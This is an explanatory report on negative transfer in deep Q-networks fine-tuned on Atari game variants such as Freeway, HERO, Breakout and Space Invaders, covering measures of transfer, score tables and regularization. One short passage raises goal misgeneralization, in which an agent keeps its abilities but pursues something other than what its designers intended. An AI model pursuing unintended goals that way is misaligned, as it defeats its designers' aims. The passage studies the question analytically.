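# Negative transfer when deep Q-networks are fine-tuned on variants of Atari games

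## Deep Q-networks, game variants and how transfer is measured

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play a video game from the picture on the screen and the changes in the score. In one kind of transfer learning, a DQN starts a new game with the weights it learned on an old one, which is meant to save training time. A person who can steer a chicken across ten lanes of traffic in the Atari game Freeway doesn't have to relearn the game when the traffic gets heavier, but a DQN sometimes learns a slightly changed game more slowly than a network that starts with random weights. This is called negative transfer.

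Freeway provides one small example of negative transfer. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) took an agent that made about 33 crossings per game in ordinary Freeway and trained it further on a version with thicker traffic and a harsher penalty for collisions. The agent was a Rainbow-IQN, a later descendant of the DQN. After 10 million frames of further training it made no crossings, while an agent that began from random weights averaged 0.74. The reused network did better in the other 14 altered versions of Freeway, mostly by a wide margin. Negative transfer therefore occurs only under some conditions, and the main task is to identify them.

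The source is the game the agent learns first, and the target is the game it learns next. A warm start means beginning on the target with weights from the source, instead of the random weights used when training from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training of some or all of the reused weights.

### How a DQN learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent sees the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward at each step. On Atari, the reward is the change in the game's score. The agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma, usually 0.99) for every step it lies in the future. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the network predicts for taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state, without needing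 to plan.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the first DQN at DeepMind and trained it on seven Atari games. Their network takes in the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single screen would not show which way a ball is moving. Convolutional layers pick out local patterns, a further layer combines them, and the last layer, the head, turns these features into one Q-value per action.

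The learning rule comes from the Bellman equation, which holds that the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available next. After each sampled experience the weights θ change as follows:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is a small step size, and the term in brackets is the error. The last factor is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises this Q-value fastest. Suppose the network estimates a Q-value of 0.50 for moving up, the reward is 0, and the best Q-value on the next screen is 0.60. The training target is then 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594 and the error is 0.094, so the update changes the weights to raise the estimate slightly.

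The θ⁻ in the formula marks the target network, a second copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally. Without it, every update would also change its own target. The training target is still partly the DQN's own prediction, unlike the fixed labels in ordinary image classification. With a warm start, the values left over from the source therefore go into the very targets that are supposed to correct them.

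The algorithm also uses a replay buffer and ε-greedy exploration. The replay buffer stores recent experiences, typically the last million, and each update uses a small batch drawn from it at random. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for this: each experience can be used in many updates, random draws break up runs of similar consecutive screens, and the training data change less abruptly when the agent's behaviour changes. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent acts at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training usually begins with ε at 1 and lowers it to about 0.01. In the fine-tuning runs of Rusu and colleagues, ε started again at 1, so even an agent that had already mastered one game began fine-tuning by acting at random.

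### What a Q-value mixes together

Written out in full, the value of an action under a given way of playing (a policy) is an average over possible futures:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

An action's Q-value depends directly on the rewards. It also depends on the game's behaviour, which determines the states that follow and therefore which rewards occur and when, and on the policy, which picks every action after the first. The network outputs one number per action and keeps no separate record of these three factors.

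In Freeway, if the next crossing is 100 decisions away, its one point has a discounted value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. One game switch makes a collision send the chicken back to the kerb instead of back one lane. If this makes the average crossing take 20 decisions longer, the value drops to about 0.30. The reward is unchanged, but the old value is now wrong, as are the values for most of the screens leading up to it. A clumsier player in the unchanged game would produce the same drop. Rusu and colleagues note that a difference confined to a few states and actions can alter values everywhere, because each value sums over whole futures that may pass through the altered part.

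An agent can still play well with wrong Q-values, because it uses only their order to choose actions. If every reward doubled, every stored value would be half what it should be, but the best action would still rank highest. In a DQN, doubling the rewards would not even make the values wrong, because Mnih and colleagues clipped all positive rewards to 1 and all negative ones to −1 during training, and later versions kept the practice. The rewards the agent receives therefore change when different events earn points, but not when the same events earn more or fewer points.

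### The Atari games and their switches

Nearly all of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software platform that runs dozens of Atari 2600 games and gives an agent the screen, the score and a joystick with 18 possible actions. At first the ALE offered each game only in its default form. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues added the original console's switches for game mode and difficulty in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017; journal version 2018). Each combination of settings is a variant, or "flavour" in some papers. The label m1d0 means mode 1, difficulty 0, and m0d0 is usually the default. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) reports that 48 games have more than one variant, with 414 variants in total across those games.

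The variants appeal to transfer researchers because nobody designed them with learning algorithms in mind. Atari's programmers wanted to entertain human players, and the console had so little memory that variants of a game could not differ much. Machado and colleagues expected this similarity to help, and wrote that "negative transfer is less likely" between variants than between separate games.

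The drawback is that the switches do not separate changes by type. Mode 12 of Breakout hides the bricks until the ball hits one, which changes the picture but not the physics. The difficulty switch in Freeway changes what a collision does. In Space Invaders the same switch widens the player's cannon, which changes both the picture and the game's behaviour, since a wider cannon is easier to hit. The modes of HERO, a game about rescuing miners from caves, start the player on later levels with different mazes. Some Breakout modes change the scoring rules, but one family of them also lets the ball break straight through the bricks. Researchers cannot use the switches to isolate the effect of a change in reward.

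The original ALE was fully deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues therefore introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator repeat the previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25. In the game Asterix, this rule cut the score of a program they built to exploit determinism from 6,909 points to 308, while a DQN's score fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. The main studies of variants all use sticky actions, which makes it less likely that an agent fails on a new variant merely because a memorised sequence no longer matches the game's timing.

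### Frames, steps and scores

Papers give the length of training in frames, the single pictures that the emulator produces at a rate of 60 per second of play. The agent chooses an action, and the emulator repeats it for a fixed number of frames, called the frame skip. Farebrother and colleagues use a frame skip of 5, so their standard run of 50 million frames, a little under ten days of play, contains 10 million agent steps. The network updates once every four agent steps, or 2.5 million times in total. Rusu and colleagues use a frame skip of 4 and call frames "environment steps", so their fine-tuning budget of 10 million environment steps comes to 2.5 million agent steps.

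Researchers measure transfer in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. The zero-shot score is the source agent's score on the target variant before it trains on that variant. Farebrother and colleagues trained a plain DQN on default Breakout for 50 million frames, then tested it on m12d0, the version with hidden bricks, where it scored 43.4. An agent trained from scratch on m12d0 for the same number of frames scored 67.6. The source agent did not generalise fully, but it scored far above an untrained network, which scores close to zero, so the gap is not negative transfer.

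Scores at a fixed budget show what happens to the head start by comparing a warm-started agent with a from-scratch agent after the same amount of training on the target. In the Breakout example, the warm-started agent scored 11.5 after 10 million frames and the from-scratch agent scored 17.7. After 50 million frames, they scored 69.1 and 67.6. A researcher who stopped at 10 million frames would report negative transfer, and one who looked only at the final scores would report a tie, since the five from-scratch runs had a standard deviation of 32.4. Both would miss that further training first lowered the warm-started agent's score from 43.4 to 11.5.

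In this report, negative transfer always means that a warm-started agent learns more slowly, or reaches a lower final score, than an agent trained from scratch on the same amount of target data. This comparison is lenient towards reuse because it ignores the 50 million frames the warm-started agent has already used on the source. Farebrother and colleagues therefore report a second baseline, trained from scratch for 100 million frames.

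The third measure takes in the whole learning curve. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, moved networks between different Atari games and summarised each pair with the area ratio, which they credit to a 2009 survey by Taylor and Stone:

area ratio = (warm-start area − from-scratch area) / from-scratch area

When both agents train for the same length, one can use their average scores in place of areas. If the from-scratch agent averages 20 points and the warm-started agent averages 15, the ratio is (15 − 20) / 20 = −0.25. Positive numbers should mean that reuse helped.

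A negative transfer ratio means that the warm-started agent did worse than the one trained from scratch, as long as the from-scratch area is comfortably above zero. Because the ratio divides by that area, a small value can exaggerate a trivial difference. If the from-scratch agent averages 0.1 and the warm-started one −0.2, a difference of 0.3 points yields a ratio of −3. If the from-scratch area is negative, the sign flips, so an agent that improves the average from −20 to −10 gets a ratio of −0.5. Several Atari games have negative scores. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and Sabatelli and Geurts report a ratio of −3.083 for a network transferred from Fishing Derby. In a game without negative scores, the ratio cannot fall below −1, which is what an agent that never scores would get. A value of −3.083 requires the two areas to have opposite signs. Most likely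 the from-scratch agent learned Pong and the warm-started one kept losing, but the size of the ratio is a poor measure of how much worse it did.

With DQV, a relative of the DQN and one of the two algorithms Sabatelli and Geurts used, Fishing Derby was the only target on which every source gave a positive ratio, up to 0.726. These ratios may not show that transfer helped, because scores in Fishing Derby often stay below zero. A different kind of learner that Machado and colleagues tested still averaged −69.2 after 200 million frames. If the from-scratch area was negative here too, and Sabatelli and Geurts applied the formula as printed, the positive ratios would mean that reuse hurt performance.

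Even with a healthy baseline, an area ratio is best read alongside the final scores, because the area may not reflect how a run ends. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent that learns early and then collapses may have a larger area than one that improves steadily. Sabatelli and Geurts call one of their own ratios misleading because it was 0.393 even though the reused network finished with a clearly worse policy.

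### A test for a tie to the reward

These measurements raise the wider question of whether an agent's abilities are stored separately from the goal it was trained to pursue. The question matters most for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. That description assumes that abilities and goals are separable. It is not obvious that they are in a DQN, since the network has no component that stores a goal, and the reward affects the network only through the Q-values.

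Every variant of Freeway rewards the agent for the same thing, getting the chicken to the far side, so a changed reward cannot explain why a warm-started agent does badly on a new variant. The game's changed behaviour may have made the stored values wrong, or the network may have trouble with a second round of training whatever the task. Slow relearning on these variants therefore does not show that the skill of dodging cars was bound up with the old reward, even though an agent might be expected to reuse a separate skill quickly.

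Slow relearning under a new reward is evidence that a network is tied to its old reward only if the same network relearns quickly when the reward is unchanged. The cleanest control starts two runs from the same trained network on the same game, one with a new reward and one with the old, and compares each with a baseline trained from scratch on the same reward. If only the run with the new reward lags behind its baseline, that is evidence of a tie to the old reward. If both lag, retraining itself is the problem, and the slow run with the new reward cannot by itself show a tie.

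Both runs must also handle the network's head in the same way and use the same exploration schedule and learning rate. Sabatelli and Geurts, who ran the unchanged-reward half of this test on a simple ball-catching game, replaced the head with random weights before every transfer, whereas Farebrother and colleagues kept it in their main experiments. A network with a new head has lost its Q-values and must relearn them even if the game is unchanged. If only one run replaced the head, a difference in learning speed could not be attributed to the reward alone.

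## Fine-tuning a plain DQN on new modes of four Atari games

Farebrother and colleagues trained a plain DQN, meaning one without regularization, for 50 million frames on the default version of each of four games (Freeway, HERO, Breakout and Space Invaders). They recorded its zero-shot scores on nine other variants of those games, then fine-tuned the whole network on each variant for another 50 million frames. For comparison, they trained a second DQN from scratch on each variant. All scores are averages over five runs with different random seeds. The same events earn points in each variant as in the default version, so a new reward cannot explain any of the slow relearning they found. The study also tried regularization, which raised most of the fine-tuned scores.

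### What changes in the nine targets

A crossing earns one point in every game on the Freeway cartridge, according to Activision's *Freeway Instructions*. Mode 1 makes the traffic thicker and faster and puts trucks in one of the two centre lanes. The variant m1d1 adds the difficulty switch, which makes the player lose more ground in each collision. Mode 4 keeps the thin traffic of the default, but the vehicles change speed at random.

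In HERO the player earns points for blasting walls, killing creatures and rescuing miners in every mode. A copy of the game's instructions on the website ctrl-alt-rees lists the starting level as 1 for the first game (m0d0), 5 for the second (m1d0) and 9 for the third (m2d0). So m1d0 is a later part of the source game, and an agent that cleared the first four levels of the default mode would reach it.

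The only Breakout target, m12d0, hides the bricks. In Space Invaders, mode 1 makes the player's shields slide from side to side, and m1d1 also widens the cannon. Going by the numbering in Rusu and colleagues' later study of 72 variants, mode 9 combines the moving shields with invisible aliens.

### Zero-shot scores and overfitting

The source agent made about 31 crossings per game in default Freeway. On m4d0, where only the vehicles' speeds differ, it made 15.8. An agent trained from scratch on m4d0 for 50 million frames made 29.9, so m4d0 is barely harder than the default once an agent has learned it. In the heavier traffic of m1d0, the source agent made only 0.2 crossings per game.

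Farebrother and colleagues also scored a player that repeats one action for the whole game. With the best choice of action, this player made 5.0 crossings on m1d0, far more than the trained network, and 23.0 on the default, where the network was trained. A player that ignores the screen can therefore get nearly three quarters of the DQN's score on the default. Most of the rest must have come from timing, which depends on the traffic.

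Zero-shot play was poor elsewhere too. On HERO m1d0, the source agent scored 82.1 and the one-action player 75.8, and on two of the three Space Invaders targets their scores were roughly equal. Breakout was the clearest success, where the source agent scored 43.4 and the one-action player 1.8.

Farebrother and colleagues tested the agent on the other variants at regular intervals during the source training on Freeway to see when the narrowness develops. Its scores on those variants rose at first, then fell while its score on the default kept improving. They call the problem overfitting because of this pattern. In supervised learning, a model overfits when its error on the training examples keeps shrinking but its error on new examples grows, because it has begun to fit peculiarities of the training set. Here, the default variant corresponds to the training set and the other variants to the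 new examples.

The one-action scores suggest an explanation for the rise and fall, though nobody tested it directly. An agent that has learned little more than to go up will score something on any road. As it learns to time its moves to the default traffic, it relies less on simply going up, and its new timing works only where cars come at the expected speeds and distances.

The analogy with overfitting is loose in one respect. In supervised learning, new examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, whereas m1d0 is a different mode of the game. The agent had not failed on new games of default Freeway, and nothing in its training rewarded behavior that would also work in other modes.

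Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, raise the related objection that people also do worse when a game gets harder, so a lower score on a harder variant need not show that the agent learned the wrong thing. They therefore altered the console's memory during play to produce variants that were mostly easier, including a version of Freeway in which the cars stand still. Volunteers practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and later played one of 15 altered games, and their scores improved on 13 of the 15. The DQN and the other deep networks lost much of their score on most of the altered games. Difficulty alone cannot explain those losses, so they are stronger evidence that the agents learn too narrowly than the 2018 variants could provide by themselves.

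### Scores after 10 and 50 million frames of fine-tuning

Negative transfer can appear only after training on the target begins. The scores below compare the warm-started agent with the from-scratch agent after equal amounts of target training.

| Target | Zero-shot | Warm start, 10M | From scratch, 10M | Warm start, 50M | From scratch, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 4.8 |
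| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 4.4 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| HERO m1d0 | 82.1 | 220.7 | 326.9 | 496.7 | 1,425.2 |
| HERO m2d0 | 33.9 | 74.4 | 116.3 | 92.5 | 326.1 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 17.7 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 258.9 | 617.8 | 203.6 | 926.1 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140.4 | 482.6 | 193.6 | 799.4 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179.0 | 354.8 | 173.0 | 574.1 | 518.0 |

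After 10 million frames, the warm-started agent trails on both HERO variants and Breakout. After 50 million, it has caught up in Breakout but still trails in HERO. It leads on the other six targets at both points, although neither agent had learned anything on Freeway m1d1 by 10 million frames.

The runs varied a great deal, so some of these deficits could easily be due to chance. One way to judge a deficit is to divide it by its standard error, which is calculated from the standard deviations and the number of runs. With five runs in each group, a deficit has to be roughly two and a half to three standard errors for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

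| Deficit of the warm start | Warm start (standard deviation) | From scratch (standard deviation) | Deficit in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout m12d0, 10M | 11.5 (10.7) | 17.7 (1.3) | 1.3 |
| HERO m1d0, 10M | 220.7 (98.2) | 326.9 (40.3) | 2.2 |
| HERO m1d0, 50M | 496.7 (362.8) | 1,425.2 (1,755.1) | 1.2 |
| HERO m2d0, 10M | 74.4 (31.7) | 116.3 (11.0) | 2.8 |
| HERO m2d0, 50M | 92.5 (26.2) | 326.1 (130.4) | 3.9 |

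The largest deficit in points, on HERO m1d0 after 50 million frames, is also the least certain. The from-scratch runs averaged 1,425 with a standard deviation of 1,755, which could have come from one run scoring nearly 5,000 and the other four about 550. In that case, the typical from-scratch run was hardly better than the typical warm-started one.

HERO m2d0 is the strongest case of negative transfer. After 50 million frames of fine-tuning, the warm-started agent still scored less than the from-scratch agent had after 10 million. But nine targets at two budgets make 18 comparisons, and one of them could easily look convincing by chance. Both agents also played badly. Rescuing a miner earns 1,000 points in HERO, so the better agent's average of 326 means it seldom finished the first level. It did not improve with another 50 million frames, scoring 323.5 after 100 million.

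The warm start may have been slower on HERO m1d0 and Breakout, where the deficits were weaker, but five runs are too few to tell. Machado and colleagues warn that a statistical test on five DQN runs may lack the power to detect real differences.

By contrast, Breakout's early drop from its zero-shot score is too large to be due to chance, and Breakout is the only target where fine-tuning lowered the agent's score. The ball bounces as before and each brick is worth the same number of points, so there was little reason for an agent that could already return the ball to get worse at it. Something in the retraining itself caused the loss.

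The fine-tuned agents still score much higher than the second baseline, agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, on Freeway m1d0 (22.5 against 7.5) and m1d1 (17.4 against 2.5). They score slightly higher on Breakout and Space Invaders m9d0, and lower on the remaining five variants. The worst case is HERO m1d0, where the agents trained from scratch, without first learning the default game, scored much higher, at 5,026.8.

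### Why the warm start helped in Freeway

Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gain on Freeway m1d0, 22.5 crossings against 4.8, to the old network's bias towards going up, rather than to a skill at dodging cars that carried over to a busier road. A chicken that moves at random almost never gets across ten lanes, so an untrained agent can play for a very long time without scoring. The old network's bias leads it to the reward more often, and it needs that reward to start learning about the new traffic.

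They liken this to optimistic initialization, in which an agent starts with value estimates that are probably too high, so that whatever it hasn't tried looks promising. Two of the three had earlier worked on the technique with Freeway as an example. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) points out that a random player has to choose "up" often enough, among 18 actions and for dozens of steps, before it scores at all. In the paper's experiments, optimistic estimates sped up a simpler learning algorithm on Freeway. The two differ in that optimistic estimates push an agent towards anything untried, while the old Freeway network pushes it towards one action that happens to be right.

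The zero-shot score of 0.2 is high enough to fit this explanation. A game of Freeway lasts 2 minutes and 16 seconds, or about 8,160 frames, so 10 million frames contain about 1,225 games. At 0.2 crossings per game, an agent that never improved would still collect about 245 points in that time. The from-scratch agents averaged 0.0 after 10 million frames.

The spread of the from-scratch runs is also consistent with this. After 50 million frames they averaged 4.8, with a standard deviation of 9.3, almost exactly what one run with 23 crossings and four runs near zero would produce. Most likely one agent found the reward by chance early enough to learn the game and the other four did not.

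*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) provides separate evidence from an agent that learns to predict its game and trains inside its own predictions. The paper notes that a random policy in Freeway will almost surely earn nothing in 100,000 frames, and that stretches of play in which "up" comes unusually often solve this problem. For this game the researchers made the agent's choice of actions much less random, so it could repeat for long stretches whichever action the network happened to favour. After the first few rewards, the agent learned where points come from. It had no earlier Freeway training, so a lucky bias towards one action was enough for it to start scoring.

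If that is what happened on m1d0, the gain is poor evidence that the network reused what it had learned about cars. A from-scratch agent with "up" weighted more heavily in its random moves might have done as well, and would have been a useful extra baseline. Researchers have since built agents that produce directed movement on their own. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, count Freeway among ten Atari games that remain especially hard. Their agent learns "options", short skills such as moving steadily towards a distant part of the screen, from the structure of the game without using the score. It can then explore by choosing a whole skill at a time, whereas a DQN explores through single random actions.

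Space Invaders is better evidence of real reuse. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) classifies Atari games by how hard it is to find good play through random moves, and lists Space Invaders as easy. A random player soon hits aliens, so finding the first reward cannot explain the fine-tuned agent's lead. After 10 million frames on m1d0, it scored 617.8 points, compared with 203.6 for the from-scratch agent. On m1d1, the source agent initially did no better than the one-action player, but after 10 million frames of fine-tuning it scored two and a half times as much as the from-scratch agent. The old weights evidently held something useful that the zero-shot score did not reveal, perhaps features that detect aliens and bombs, though the scores cannot distinguish such features from a partly working habit of aiming.

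### Why HERO was different

Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the HERO agent had memorised particular trajectories through the default mazes. Sticky actions prevent it from relying on a fixed sequence of joystick moves, but the network could still have learned which move to make for each picture along a familiar route. On level 9 the walls and shafts look much as they did on level 1 but are in different places, so a familiar-looking corner can trigger a move that leads nowhere.

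On this account, the old policy determined where the agent went, and therefore what it learned from, in both games, which helped in Freeway and hurt in HERO. Every road in Freeway runs the same way, so going up is always right, whereas HERO's mazes have no common direction. The 2016 classification adds a second reason. It puts both games among those where random moves are not enough, but rewards are sparse in Freeway and dense in HERO. A HERO agent trained from scratch gets points for walls and creatures early on, as its score of 326.9 after 10 million frames shows. It does not need an old policy to lead it to its first reward, so a warm start helps less and the old policy's bad habits matter more.

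The evidence that the agent memorised routes is still indirect. Its zero-shot score of 82.1, after averaging about 9,000 on the default, could result from memorisation or from levels 5 and 9 being much harder, as the from-scratch scores suggest they are. Testing it on new mazes as easy as level 1 would distinguish these explanations, but none of HERO's switches provides such mazes. The regularized agent scored much better than the plain one on m1d0, with the same mazes and points, which does favour some form of over-specialization in the plain network's weights.

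Stale Q-values may also have contributed to the negative transfer. An agent that has learned to clear levels predicts a long run of rewards from an opening screen. On m2d0 it dies early, but the inflated values feed into its training targets and take time to come down. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Space Invaders agents also started with values from an easier variant and improved quickly.

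Farebrother and colleagues also continued training a DQN on default HERO from 50 to 100 million frames, and its score rose from 9,034.4 to 13,961.0. A plain DQN trained on HERO for 50 million frames can evidently still learn when the game stays the same, so a general inability to learn is not the most likely reason for its failure on m2d0. But that run continued without interruption, with a replay buffer full of its own recent games, so it doesn't show how much restarting training on the same game would have lowered the score.

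## Dropout and weight penalties during the first training

If a DQN does badly on new variants because it has fitted the default version too closely, a training method that discourages close fitting should help. Farebrother and colleagues tried two such methods, dropout and an ℓ2 penalty on large weights, both long established in image classification. They used them together while the DQN learned the default version of each game, then fine-tuned the network on the same nine variants as before. Few deep reinforcement learning researchers used either method at the time. Researchers usually tested an agent on the game it had trained on, where fitting too closely does no visible harm.

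### How the two methods change training

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a plain DQN, this is the squared error between a Q-value and its training target. The ℓ2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights:

loss = [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]² + λ Σ θᵢ²

The constant λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and Farebrother and colleagues used 10⁻⁴. The penalty shrinks each weight by a small fraction of its size at every update, so a weight stays large only if learning from the agent's experience keeps pushing it away from zero.

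The penalty sums the squares of the weights, so one large weight adds more to it than several small ones with the same total. Suppose ten features of the screen all respond equally to an approaching car. The network could produce the same Q-value by giving one feature a weight of 1 and the rest 0, or by giving all ten a weight of 0.1. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 in the second, so the penalty favours using all ten. A truck, which appears only in the busier modes of Freeway, might activate only seven of those features. A network that uses all ten would still respond to the truck, though somewhat less than to a car, while a network that uses only one might not respond at all.

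Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal units to zero at each update. Farebrother and colleagues dropped units with a probability of 0.05 in the convolutional layers and 0.1 in the first dense layer, which combines the local patterns that the convolutional layers detect. If the network recognised one corner of one HERO maze through five units of the dense layer firing together, all five would be present in only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of updates. Training therefore favours units that are useful in many combinations, and these are more likely to be useful in another maze.

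Dropout and weight penalties may not improve transfer. Neither method uses any information about the next variant, and either one could weaken a feature that the variant needs.

### Scores after regularized training

The table gives scores on four of the nine targets, all after 50 million frames of training on the target. The from-scratch agents had no regularization.

| Target | Regularized warm start | Plain warm start | From scratch |
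|---|---|---|---|
| HERO m1d0 | 4,104.6 | 496.7 | 1,425.2 |
| HERO m2d0 | 211.0 | 92.5 | 326.1 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 96.1 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 1,033.5 | 926.1 | 753.6 |

On HERO m1d0, regularization raised the fine-tuned score more than eightfold. The regularized and unregularized agents had learned from the same rewards on the source and faced the same mazes and rewards on the target, so the old rewards alone can't explain the unregularized agent's poor score. Something else in its weights lowered its score, and regularization prevented much of this effect.

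The regularized agent's lead over the from-scratch agent is less certain because the from-scratch runs varied so widely. Agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames still averaged more than the regularized agent, at 5,026.8.

On HERO m2d0, the clearest case of negative transfer without regularization, the warm start still trails training from scratch by 115 points, but the evidence for a real deficit is now much weaker. The from-scratch average alone has a standard error of about 58 points, so the deficit is at most 2.0 standard errors, and less once the spread of the warm-started runs is included. The plain agent's deficit was 3.9 standard errors.

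In Breakout, the regularized agent scored higher than all the others, including those trained from scratch for 100 million frames. Its 28.5-point lead over the shorter from-scratch runs is again at most 2.0 standard errors, because those runs varied so much.

Farebrother and colleagues also argue that reuse saves data. For two new variants, they count 150 million frames with reuse and 200 million without it. Reuse takes 50 million frames for the source training and 50 million for each round of fine-tuning, while training from scratch takes 100 million for each agent. The two approaches use the same number of frames for a single variant, and reuse saves 50 million frames for each additional one.

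Reuse saves frames only if the from-scratch agents are given 100 million. If 50 million is enough for them, reuse always takes more frames in total, by the length of the source training. The saving also depends on the fine-tuned agents playing as well as the from-scratch ones. On the two busy Freeway roads, even those first trained without dropout or weight penalties did. In HERO, the from-scratch agents had the higher average score on both variants after 100 million frames, so reuse saved frames there but led to lower scores.

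### Reusing only the convolutional layers

Farebrother and colleagues also tried copying only the convolutional layers from the regularized network and giving the later layers random weights. Copying the whole network usually worked better, so the later layers generally held useful information. The exception was HERO m2d0, where the agent scored 455.2 with only the convolutional layers copied, 211.0 with the whole network copied, and 326.1 when trained from scratch.

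This result might suggest, but does not establish, that the harmful specialization is mostly in the later layers. On this reading, the convolutional layers detect only local patterns such as walls and creatures, which change little from level to level, so a memorised route through the first few mazes would have to be stored mostly in the later layers. Discarding those layers would then remove the routes and keep the useful features.

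At least two other explanations fit equally well. New later layers also remove the inflated Q-values that the agent brings from the easier levels, which would help even an agent that had memorised nothing. Fresh weights may also learn more readily than weights that have been through a long training, whatever the game. HERO m1d0 is hard to reconcile with the idea of stored routes, because its mazes also differ from the ones at the start of the default game, yet the whole network did better there. Routes from the early levels may do less damage on level 5 than on level 9, but nobody has tested this.

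This result is weak evidence. The lead over the from-scratch agent is 129 points, or at most 2.2 standard errors calculated as before, and it is the only exception among nine targets. A score of 455 is also still poor for HERO. The reversal does not yet show which part of the network causes the negative transfer, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment on many unfamiliar mazes, replacing the dense layer and the head separately.

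### Better features, or just less specialization?

Regularization lowered scores on the source games. In default Breakout, the regularized DQN scored 34.1 after 50 million frames, while the plain one scored 72.5. But the regularized DQN was a better starting point for fine-tuning on the version with hidden bricks. Dropout and the weight penalty may have produced more general features. Or they may only have kept the agent from specializing as much as the plain one, in which case any other way of limiting specialization would have worked as well.

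Stopping the source training early would also limit how closely the agent fits the default game. The plain agent's scores on other Freeway variants rose and then fell while it trained on the default, so an agent stopped near the peak would be less specialized and need less computation to train. Farebrother and colleagues did not fine-tune such an agent. One could test this directly in Breakout by stopping a plain DQN when it reaches 34.1 on the default, then fine-tuning both it and the regularized one. If the two learned equally fast, we would not need to assume that regularization had improved the features.

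*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested dropout and a weight penalty on a different kind of learner, in a platform game with separate training and test levels. Both methods narrowed the performance gap between training and test levels, dropout by less than the penalty. But agents with dropout took longer to learn, and they trained for 512 million steps instead of 256 million. Farebrother and colleagues trained all their agents for the same 50 million frames. If dropout also slowed their DQN, the agent was at an earlier stage of learning when training stopped.

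The closest later check on early stopping comes from Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They moved DQNs between Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong, with a new head for each game, but did not compare dropout or weight penalties. After 10 million steps on the source game, a warm start raised the DQN's score in four of the six pairings, made no difference in one, and halved the score in Pong after training on Space Invaders (5.89 against 11.78 from scratch). When they trained for 200 million steps on the source instead, they found only neutral or negative transfer. They suspect the cause is plasticity loss, a decline in the network's ability to learn anything new.

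So the length of the source training can matter a good deal even when regularization stays the same. But this is limited evidence about the 2018 results. Halvagal and colleagues switched between whole games, ran only three seeds, and found just one gain larger than the standard deviations of the scores. If a step means one decision by the agent, as it does in the software they used, their short training of 10 million steps was exactly as long as the source training of Farebrother and colleagues. The result therefore gives no reason to think that the 2018 agents had trained for too long.

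#### The missing regularized baseline

The from-scratch agents trained without dropout or a penalty, so the comparison changes both the starting weights and the training method used to produce them, which can be misleading. In an image classification experiment, Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, trained a classifier on a tenth of a data set, continued on the whole set, and compared it with a new network trained only on the whole set. Dropout raised the accuracy of the warm-started network by 10.9 percentage points and that of the new network by 10.1. Someone who had tried dropout only on the warm-started network would have wrongly attributed the gain to reusing weights.

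The missing baseline probably matters less in the Atari experiments. Dropout and the penalty lowered the DQN's scores on the default games, so there is little reason to expect them to raise the scores of an agent trained from scratch on a variant. If anything, the plain from-scratch agent was probably the stronger baseline. This is a guess based on other versions of the games, however, and it would be most worth checking on HERO m1d0, where the from-scratch runs varied greatly.

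It is also unclear whether dropout and the weight penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. If Farebrother and colleagues switched them off, the regularized and plain agents differed only in their starting weights, which would make the comparison a cleaner test of whether the first training produced something reusable. If both stayed on, the agents also trained differently on the target, and some of the gain might come from steadier learning there.

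#### Settings chosen on Freeway

Farebrother and colleagues chose the strength of the weight penalty and the dropout rates using scores on Freeway variants that they later reported as results. Settings chosen this way will look somewhat better on those variants than on new ones, partly because the selection favors settings that had lucky runs. The Freeway improvements are therefore weaker evidence than those in the other three games.

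These settings do not seem specific to Freeway. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports the best results in the platform game with a weight penalty of 10⁻⁴ and a dropout probability of 0.1, the same values that Farebrother and colleagues used for the penalty and for dropout in the dense layer.

### Later tests of the two methods

Later studies of dropout and weight penalties each test part of the idea. None of those described here repeats the comparison on Atari variants with the most important controls missing from the 2018 work, an early-stopped source agent and a regularized from-scratch baseline.

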